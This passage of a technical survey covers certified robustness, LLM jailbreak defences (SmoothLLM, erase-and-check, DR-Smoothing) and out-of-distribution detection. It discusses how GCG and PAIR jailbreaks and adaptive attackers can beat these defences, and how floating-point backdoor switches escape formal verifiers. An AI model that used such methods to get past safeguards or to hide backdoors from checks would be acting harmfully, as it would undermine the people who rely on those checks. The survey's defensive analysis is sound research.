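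Each extra check also makes it more likely that a safe prompt will be wrongly flagged. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently each time, 586 checks would reject 44% of safe prompts. Removing words can also change a prompt's meaning. For example, removing the last word from a question about building a bomb shelter leaves a question about building a bomb. Kumar and colleagues measured much better results than the calculation above suggests, partly because they had trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

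### SmoothLLM and its assumption

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that, for some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a GCG suffix's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and sends them all to the language model. A separate judge decides whether each response is objectionable, and the system picks one of the responses that agree with the majority verdict.

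Its guarantee assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix change. For example, a prompt might have 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, with 24 characters changed at random in each copy. If k = 8, the attack fails on a given copy with probability 0.86, the chance that at least eight of the changes fall in the suffix. With ten copies, the majority vote stops the attack more than 99.9% of the time.

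Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They used GCG and PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes the jailbreak in ordinary language. The success rate fell steadily as more characters changed but did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with scattered random changes, they fitted the curve

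success rate ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which gives 4.4% after six changed characters and never falls below 1.3%.

They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that after k or more changes the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. For k = 6 and ε = 0.05, an attack on the same prompt fails on at least 93% of the copies. With ten copies, the formula then gives the defence a success probability well above their target of 95%.

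However, the measured success rate is an average over many attacks, while the formula needs a limit on the success rate of each one. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every random change and the others survive none. The average is still 5%, but the defence fails against those 5% of suffixes however many copies it uses. An attacker would look for such suffixes, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra's threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the perturbed copies. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resisted adaptive versions of GCG, but they measured this rather than proved it. In Gaussian smoothing, the certifier estimates the vote on the actual input, whereas SmoothLLM's theorem assumes that the attack will fail on most copies, which is what a certificate should prove.

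The same problem affects a later method, DR-Smoothing, by Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. It damages each copy of the prompt and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, because a language model may respond unpredictably to garbled text. Let a be the probability that the model refuses a harmful request in one such copy. Lin and colleagues proved that a vote over N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

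a ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) ).

For ε = 0.05, the refusal rate a must be at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. The theorem is valid, but it does not show that any model reaches these rates. Lin and colleagues use the inequality a(q) ≥ a(0) + Lq to relate a to q, the share of the prompt that the method changes, and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, while this inequality requires a minimum rate, which is another assumption about the attack.

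*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) aims for a guarantee against every change within a stated budget. It proposes randomly removing parts of the user's message while leaving intact the application's instructions and the chat template, which the application needs to work. Its threat model assumes the attack is entirely in the user's message, so it does not cover hostile changes to the application's instructions.

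### Why harmful output is hard to specify

A certificate for an image classifier concerns whether the predicted class stays the same, which a program can check exactly. A language model can phrase the same refusal in thousands of ways, so a guarantee that its output never changes would be unattainable and unnecessary. The relevant property is that no response is harmful, though Robey and colleagues acknowledge that this is often a subjective judgement. They assume a function that returns 1 for an objectionable response and 0 for any other. In practice, this function may be a search for set phrases, another language model, a trained classifier or a human reviewer, and these can disagree.

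Lin and colleagues' vote distinguishes acceptance from refusal, which is easier to detect than whether a response gives harmful help, but is not the same property. A response that begins with "Sure, here is" may contain nothing useful, and one that begins with an apology may go on to give the instructions. The usefulness of a guarantee about the judge's verdict therefore depends on the judge's accuracy, and if the judge is a language model, an attacker can try to obtain a response that misleads it too.

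Permitted edits can also change the right answer. Adding a few words to a harmless question can turn it into a dangerous request, so a guarantee that the model treats all nearby prompts alike would sometimes require the wrong behaviour. Erase-and-check avoids part of this difficulty by certifying in one direction only. It guarantees that added tokens cannot make a recognised harmful prompt pass as safe, but allows a safe prompt to become harmful. The guarantee covers only the filter's label for the prompt, not the language model's response.

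## Where a certified prediction can still be wrong or unsafe

A certificate proves that a classifier gives the same answer for every input the threat model allows. Anyone who relies on it for safety also makes four assumptions, each of which has failed in experiments: that this answer is right, that the threat model covers the changes that matter, that the running software matches the network in the proof, and that results on test images carry over to later inputs.

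### Certified but wrong

Many certified predictions are wrong even without an attack. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified the predictions of three small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They report the share of test images with a certificate as well as the certified accuracy, so the certified errors follow by subtraction:

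| Dataset | l2 radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Errors among certified predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22.1% |

The CIFAR-10 network has only 57.7% clean accuracy, and a better network would make fewer wrong predictions that are certified. But a system in use has no true labels, so its wrong certified predictions cannot be identified.

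A certificate also gives no information about whether someone has tampered with the input, according to Cullen and colleagues. They point out that the certified radius is a safe distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, although researchers often describe it as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the input is already an adversarial example, the nearest input with a different prediction may be the clean original. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate is a reliable signal.

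This is true of a certificate alone, but a certificate is informative when there is also a limit on the attacker. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the system acts only on predictions certified to a radius of 0.5 or more. The original image then lies inside the certified ball around the altered one, so the classifier gives both the same class. The prediction can be wrong only if it would have been wrong without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers known to stay within the certified norm ball. Their objection applies when an attacker can go further than the designers assumed.

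Such an attacker still has to move the image a certain distance, because certified balls with different classes cannot overlap. If the original image has a certified radius of 0.5, a wrong prediction with the same radius requires a move of at least 1.0. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that people may hardly notice such moves. Their Shadow Attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change δ. It maximises

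S(x + δ) − λ₁·C(δ) − λ₂·TV(δ) − λ₃·D(δ),

where S is high if the classifier gives the same wrong class to many noisy copies of the image, which is what earns a certificate from randomised smoothing. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous. C penalises large average changes in each colour, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changes that affect red, green and blue differently. The result looks like a soft shadow or a patch of light. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a certificate with a large radius.

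The attack found a wrong class for every image on which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. The average certified radii were:

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
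| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a system that required a certified radius of at least 0.5 would reject an average natural image and accept an average attacked one. On ImageNet, the attacked images had clearly smaller radii than the natural ones at the two higher noise levels. The attack may have been weaker there because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes per image to save computation.

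The certificates remain technically correct, since the attack makes larger changes than they cover. For an image with certified radii of 0.47 before the attack and 0.65 after it, the change must have an l2 length of at least 1.12. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by about five steps out of 255 reaches that length. The attack therefore exposes a weakness in the l2 threat model, which treats a faint change of lighting as a large one.

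Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers. If the published radius is 0.5, an attacker knows that no adversarial example lies within 0.5 of the image and can start searching further out. They support this claim by citing their own earlier work and add no new measurements. Knowing the radius can shorten a search, but it cannot create an adversarial example that was not already there. White-box attackers also gain little from published radii, because they can run the certifier themselves. The claim therefore matters mainly for black-box attackers, and showing radii only to trusted users, as Cullen and colleagues recommend, is an easy precaution against them.

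They worry more broadly that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections. They answer the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none by saying that false confidence could cancel the benefit. They offer no data to support this prediction about how people behave.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

Lighting changes, rotations and stickers can fall outside the usual norm balls. A ball can also be so large that it contains images that belong to another class. A classifier certified for the whole ball must then get those images wrong.

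In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST at l-infinity radii of 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a grey stroke of 0.4 on the black background. Their automated attack finds the nearest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moves the original towards it as far as the radius allows. They also made some examples by hand. A group of people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

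| l-infinity radius | Automated attack | Examples made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network with 87% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4 agreed with the human labellers on only 60% of the examples generated automatically and 12% of those made by hand. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. More robust networks disagreed with people more often. Even networks that were robust only at radii below 0.1 did worse on these examples than undefended ones.

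Tramèr and colleagues proved that if the distance measure does not match human judgement, any certified radius either excludes some harmless changes or includes some that alter an image's true class. Suppose a change of size 2 can turn an image into another class, while some harmless change has size 3. A certificate at radius 1.5 does not cover the harmless change, and one at radius 3 forces an error on the image that changed class. Avoiding both failures would require a distance measure that places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a measure, one could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so constructing the measure is as hard as solving the original task.

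How much this problem matters depends on how large the radius is for the task. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. The usual l-infinity radius on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is about a thirteenth of the 0.4 used on MNIST. In their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an l2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22, while the usual certificates stop at an l2 radius of 3. Smaller changes can probably also alter the class, but certified radii for photographs are more likely to be too small than too large. For text, even a radius of one word can be too large, as when "hates" replaces "likes".

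### Rounding errors and networks that change when deployed

Most of the proofs treat weights and scores as exact real numbers. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) gives 16,777,216 again.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified balls. Linear classifiers are an easy target because their certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary, so any rounding up makes it too large. The attacks also worked, at least sometimes, on neural networks whose certificates leave a safety margin. The errors they exploited ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³. An error of 10⁻¹³ makes little practical difference, because an attacker who can reach the edge of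 the ball can probably go just beyond it, but large errors can make a certificate worthless. As a remedy, Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, in which the certifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the exact value always lies in between.

Careful rounding keeps the proof valid for the exact network, but the deployed network is a different function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier "theoretically sound" if its bounds hold for the exact network and "practically sound" if they hold for the outputs that the deployed network can produce. The two networks' outputs can differ because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

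In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum of 512 ones, plus 2⁵³, minus 2⁵³, depends on the order of addition. If the computer adds the ones first, it gets 512. If it starts with 2⁵³, each added 1 is lost to rounding, and the result is 0. A verifier that adds the ones first computes an interval that contains only 512, which leaves out the possible result of 0.

An attacker can build a neuron from such a sum and use it as a switch for a backdoor. A property of the machine that runs the network then triggers the backdoor, regardless of the input. Szász and colleagues planted such switches in an MNIST network and checked them with eight verifiers in ten configurations, including earlier tools related to alpha-beta-CROWN. When a backdoor was active, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%.

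| What activates the backdoor | Active in | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit or 64-bit) | the chosen format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest (the sum above) | none of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

In one environment, a graphics processor running PyTorch, the easy backdoor was active when the network processed images one at a time but not when it processed them in batches of ten.

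These attacks require someone to tamper with the network, and an honestly trained one is unlikely to contain such a switch. They matter most to people who download a network from a stranger and hope that verification will reveal any hidden behaviour. If the deployment environment always uses the same order of operations, number format and rounding, a verifier that follows them exactly is practically sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as another possible solution.

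### Errors in the certifier

A certifier is a program and can contain ordinary bugs. Tobler and colleagues found two bugs and a rounding problem in the software for GloRo, the method with an extra "not certified" class.

The most serious bug affects the calculation of Lipschitz constants. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's predictions and true sensitivity essentially unchanged. The GloRo software then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the software had certified as robust.

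The software estimates the Lipschitz constant of a layer by *power iteration*. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, where M is the weight matrix, dividing v by its length after each step to keep the numbers manageable. It then measures how much M stretches the result. To avoid dividing by zero, the programmers added 10⁻⁹ to the length. When a layer's weights are very small, this added number is larger than the length, so v shrinks at every step and the estimate is far too low.

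Power iteration is unsafe even without the bug. It measures how much the matrix stretches one particular vector, which can't exceed the true constant, the largest stretch of any vector. If the program stops early, its estimate is too low and the certified radius is too large. Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier instead uses *Gram iteration*, which approaches the constant from above. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM. After n steps, the certifier takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the resulting matrix's largest stretch. It then takes n further square roots to undo the repeated multiplication.

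Take a layer that doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, so that its true constant is 2, and start power iteration from the vector (1, 1):

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping power iteration at step 0 would make the certified radius 26% too large, while stopping Gram iteration there would make it 11% too small. Power iteration can also fail completely, because if it starts from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 no matter how many steps it runs.

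The second bug is in how the GloRo software handled ties. An input whose class scores are all equal lies exactly on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero, but the software certified it at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for all three of their datasets. Because of the rounding problem, the software can compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with extremely small weights and certify every input.

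On normally trained networks, the verified certifier gave certified accuracies within about 0.2 percentage points of the original software's, so published GloRo results are probably not far off. But an attacker can exploit the bugs by crafting a network or an input that triggers them. For example, someone could publish a fragile network that appears highly robust when others test it.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The proofs show that every certificate the program issues is correct, assuming a few standard facts of linear algebra. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors in its own work. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but afterwards each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. So far the certifier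 handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. The proofs also assume that the network computes exactly, so they do not close the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited.

Other certifiers are much harder to verify because their software is large and complex. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks only the mathematical rules behind methods that propagate bounds. A designer writes each rule, such as the two straight lines that enclose a ReLU, in a small special-purpose language. The paper's tool, ProveSound, tries to prove that whenever the bounds on the incoming values are correct, the bounds on the result are correct too. The proof covers networks of any layout, so designers no longer need to write a long proof by hand for every new method. ProveSound would not have caught the GloRo bugs, which were in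 the code, not the mathematics.

### From test images to future inputs

Certified accuracy describes one trained network on one set of test images. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the seed and verified each on the same 100 images with alpha-beta-CROWN. Accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an l-infinity radius of 0.007, the share of certified images averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

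Le and Cao compared this spread with the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, including those on BRONet and LipNeXt. The largest gain in each paper was between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. However, Le and Cao trained their networks with the ordinary loss, whereas most of the eleven papers train directly for robustness, which may make results much more stable. Le and Cao also chose radii at which certification was starting to fail, where small differences between networks have a large effect. The experiment is a good reason to ask for results from several seeds, but it does not show that the published gains are due to chance.

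Picking the seed with the best result does not always help. Le and Cao divided the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on images of the surface of Mars, where the task is to recognise frost. The spread between seeds was also smaller on the Mars images, about 5 to 12 points. With only 100 images per network, chance alone can produce a spread of up to 5 points, so it may explain part of the difference between the Mars networks.

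The number of test images also limits how precisely certified accuracy can be estimated for later inputs. The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points for a result of 66% on 10,000 images, and about 10 points for a result of 54% on 100 images. These margins assume that later inputs come from the same source as the test images. A network with limited sensitivity to input changes can certify each new input as it arrives, but a system whose verification is too slow for this has only the estimate from the test set.

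*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) defines the quantity that matters for later inputs as the probability that a randomly drawn input is classified correctly and has no adversarial example within the radius. Nobody can compute this probability directly, because even a small MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound and accuracy under attack gives an upper bound, but the two are often far apart.

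Mu and Lim therefore propose a statistical test based on *probabilistic robustness*, which concerns how often a model fails on random changes within the ball. Measuring this takes much less computation, and it is useful for sensor noise and other accidental changes. But if only one in a million of an image's 10²⁰⁰ neighbours is misclassified, there are still 10¹⁹⁴ adversarial examples, and an attacker can search for them by following the gradient instead of sampling at random.

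## Uncertainty scores and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A certified prediction can be wrong, and it must be wrong if the input belongs to none of the classes. A network that sorts photographs of animals has to label a photograph of a car as some animal, and it may do so with high confidence and a large certified radius. The car photograph is an *out-of-distribution input*, one from a source unlike the one that produced the training data. An uncertainty score should be high for such inputs, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

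### Noise in the data and ignorance of the model

A classifier can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because its training did not prepare it for the input. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) uses the standard terms aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous no matter how many digits the model has trained on. A Greek letter also confuses a digit classifier, but training on Greek letters would remove that uncertainty.

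A single list of class probabilities does not separate noise from ignorance. Suppose several networks, trained separately, classify an image as a 1 or a 7. If every network gives each digit 50%, they agree that the image is ambiguous. If half the networks are certain of a 1 and the other half of a 7, the average is also 50% each, but the networks disagree, which suggests that the training data did not settle the question. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits, and the entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

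H(average prediction) = average of H(single predictions) + disagreement.

For the ambiguous image, the equation gives 1 = 1 + 0, and for the divided networks it gives 1 = 0 + 1. The second term, the disagreement between networks, measures the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.

### Six uncertainty scores

The simplest score is the top softmax probability. The softmax function turns the class scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities,

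pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and a low value of the largest pᵢ suggests an unfamiliar input. Class scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.665. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same value, because softmax depends only on the differences.

The *energy* score keeps the overall size of the class scores:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The energy is −2.41 for class scores of 2, 1 and 0, and −12.41 for scores of 12, 11 and 10. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger class scores, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input.

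The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the values in a late layer of the network, called features. For each class c, the designer computes the average feature vector μ_c over the training images, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features usually vary around these averages. If h is the feature vector of a new input, the score is

min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Suppose one feature has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 0.01. A deviation of 1 adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 100 in the second, where such deviations are rare.

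A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks, often about five, trained from different random starting weights. The disagreement term from the entropy formula is a natural uncertainty score. With five networks, training and prediction each take about five times as much computation as with one.

*Monte Carlo dropout* imitates an ensemble with a single network by switching off random neurons at each of many runs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe a version that measures the variance of the probability vectors F₁(x), …, F_L(x) from L runs:

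U(x) = average of ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖average of Fᵣ(x)‖².

If one run returns (1, 0) and another (0, 1), U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both return (0.5, 0.5), U is zero, so the score does not measure ambiguity that is the same in every run. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs per image.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts from the similarity between inputs, k(x, x′). In its basic form, for predicting numbers, its uncertainty about the underlying function at x is

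v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ,

where kₓ lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, K contains the similarities among the training inputs, and s² is the noise in the data. Take a single training input, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and s² = 0.01. The uncertainty is 0.01 at the training input, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. It rises to a fixed ceiling away from the data, which is the behaviour one would want. But for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, K has 2.5 billion entries, and the distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure of similarity. Researchers therefore use approximations, often on the features of a neural network.

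### From a score to a detector

A detector needs a threshold λ, and it flags every input with a score of λ or more. Suppose a score takes only four values, and a test with 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images gives these counts:

| Score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 60 |

With a threshold of λ = 4, the detector finds 60% of the unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. Lowering λ to 2 raises these rates to 95% and 50%. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under this curve is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a higher score than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Here it is 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

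The *false-positive rate at 95% detection* (FPR@95) describes a single threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the most widely used benchmark for these detectors, counts unfamiliar images as the positives. In the example, the detector finds 95% of unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 50%, so its FPR@95 is 50%. *AOE* (2026) counts familiar images as the positives instead. The threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images is λ = 4, and 40% of unfamiliar images pass it, so the FPR@95 is 40%. Two papers can therefore report different FPR@95 values for the same scores. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images, also sets its threshold on familiar images. An operator can do the same before deployment because it requires no examples of the unfamiliar inputs to come.

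Neither number measures how many alarms will be correct. If only one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, the detector with λ = 2 raises 5,045 alarms in 10,000 inputs, of which 95 are correct. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### OpenOOD results for near and far data

OpenOOD divides unfamiliar images into near and far sets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects. The far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet covers so many subjects that Zhang and colleagues could not divide the sets by content, so they used "near" for those on which detectors did badly. The gap between near and far results on ImageNet is therefore partly due to how the sets were defined.

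*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists results on the far out-of-distribution datasets for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class.

| Score | AUROC, plants and animals (iNaturalist) | AUROC, textures | AUROC, mixed objects (OpenImage-O) | Average AUROC | Average FPR@95 |
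|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 88.4% | 82.4% | 84.9% | 85.2% | 51.5% |
| Energy | 90.6% | 88.7% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 38.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.7% | 89.8% | 69.3% | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 87.2% | 86.1% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 40.9% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance is the best of the four on textures and by far the worst on the other two sets, so a designer who had tested it only on textures would have chosen badly.

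Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for Swin-T, a small vision transformer. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to compare each image with texts for the known classes and with other, "negative" texts.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 |
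|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SSB-hard (near) | softmax, Swin-T | 71.8% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | softmax, Swin-T | 81.7% | 61.2% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (far) | softmax, Swin-T | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | CLIP | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | CLIP | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | CLIP | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (far) | CLIP | 100.0% | 0.0% |

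The perfect result on MNIST shows only that a detector can tell handwritten digits from photographs. The CLIP results also warrant some caution, because CLIP was trained on a very large collection of images that may well have included the supposedly unfamiliar subjects.

The new method in *Vendi Novelty Scores* has the best average FPR@95 on Swin-T, 39.2% compared with 57.9% for softmax. But its rate on SSB-hard is 70.0%, and other methods beat it on iNaturalist and textures. ASH, which removes many of the values in a late layer before computing the energy, has an average AUROC of 45.4% on the same network, worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues had already found that no method is best on every dataset. The way a network was trained may also matter. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) isolates this factor by comparing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. It also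 gives separate scores for familiar images that the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, because a detector based on confidence can easily mistake the latter for unfamiliar inputs.

Older results are often inflated. Many researchers tuned their detectors on the test images, and in the first version of OpenOOD some classes of unfamiliar images appeared in both training and testing. Most tests also leave out familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector should accept it and the classifier should label it correctly. When Zhang and colleagues added such images to the familiar set, all current methods had serious difficulty.

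### Calibration under shift

*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a classifier makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence and 700 are right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of this gap across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all class scores by a number T chosen using held-out familiar data. With T = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.665 to 0.506. The same T then applies to every later input, including those from a changed source.

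In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles and several other methods on images that were increasingly rotated, blurred or otherwise damaged. All the methods became less well calibrated as the damage increased. Good calibration on ordinary test images did not guarantee good calibration on damaged ones, and temperature scaling lost much of its advantage. Ensembles performed best overall, and about five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Newer architectures seem to be less affected. Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that recent image models without convolutions, including vision transformers, were among the best calibrated and lost less calibration under distribution shift.

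Attacks can also worsen calibration. The classifier in Boughdiri and colleagues' system has a calibration error of 1.8 points on clean images and 5.4 to 6.7 points on five kinds of attacked images.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can look familiar

Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks become almost fully confident far from the training data. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number t, then beyond some point no ReLU switches on or off, and each class score changes linearly with t. If the top score rises faster than the others, the gap grows without limit and the top softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of 0.1t, the confidence is 73% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 100. The result holds for almost every direction x, under a mild condition on the weights.

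The theorem shows that a standard ReLU network will not automatically become unsure as inputs become stranger. The energy score has the same weakness whenever the top class score keeps rising, but a Gaussian process with the similarity function used above does not. The theorem does not by itself explain confident errors on photographs, because pixel values have a limited range and real images therefore cannot go arbitrarily far.

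Generative models estimate directly how probable each image is, but they can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher probability densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. In many dimensions, the points of highest density can be very unlike typical samples. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest for the blank image in which every value is 0, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as for a typical sample, yet almost all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 away from that image. House-number images are smoother than CIFAR-10 images and vary less, so they lie nearer the high-density middle. Carlini and Wagner found a similar problem with a detector that estimates density from a network's features. On CIFAR-10, 80%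 of adversarial examples had a higher estimated density than the original images.

A better score cannot solve the problem in full generality. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that no learning method can find a near-optimal detector for every possible unfamiliar distribution if it sees only familiar data. A small example gives the idea. Familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all future inputs will be unfamiliar. They may all fall in the upper half of this range or all in the lower half. If the learner knew which, it could flag that half and make errors on 25% of inputs. But its training data look the same in both cases, so it has to choose the same rule for both. Suppose it flags a share a of the lower half and a share b of the upper half. Its error rate is

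0.25(a + b) + 0.5(1 − b) if the unfamiliar inputs are in the upper half, and
0.25(a + b) + 0.5(1 − a) if they are in the lower half.

The average of the two is 50% for every choice of a and b, so the learner does no better than chance in at least one case.

The example depends on familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping. Fang and colleagues also identified restricted settings in which learning is possible, including some without overlap. Their theorem therefore does not rule out a detector that works well on the kinds of unfamiliar input a particular system will meet, but a claim to detect all unfamiliar inputs requires an assumption about what those inputs can be.

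### Attacks on detectors

An attacker who chooses the inputs can look for one that fools the classifier and has a low uncertainty score. Carlini and Wagner tried this against ten detectors from seven papers. Their basic attack looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′),

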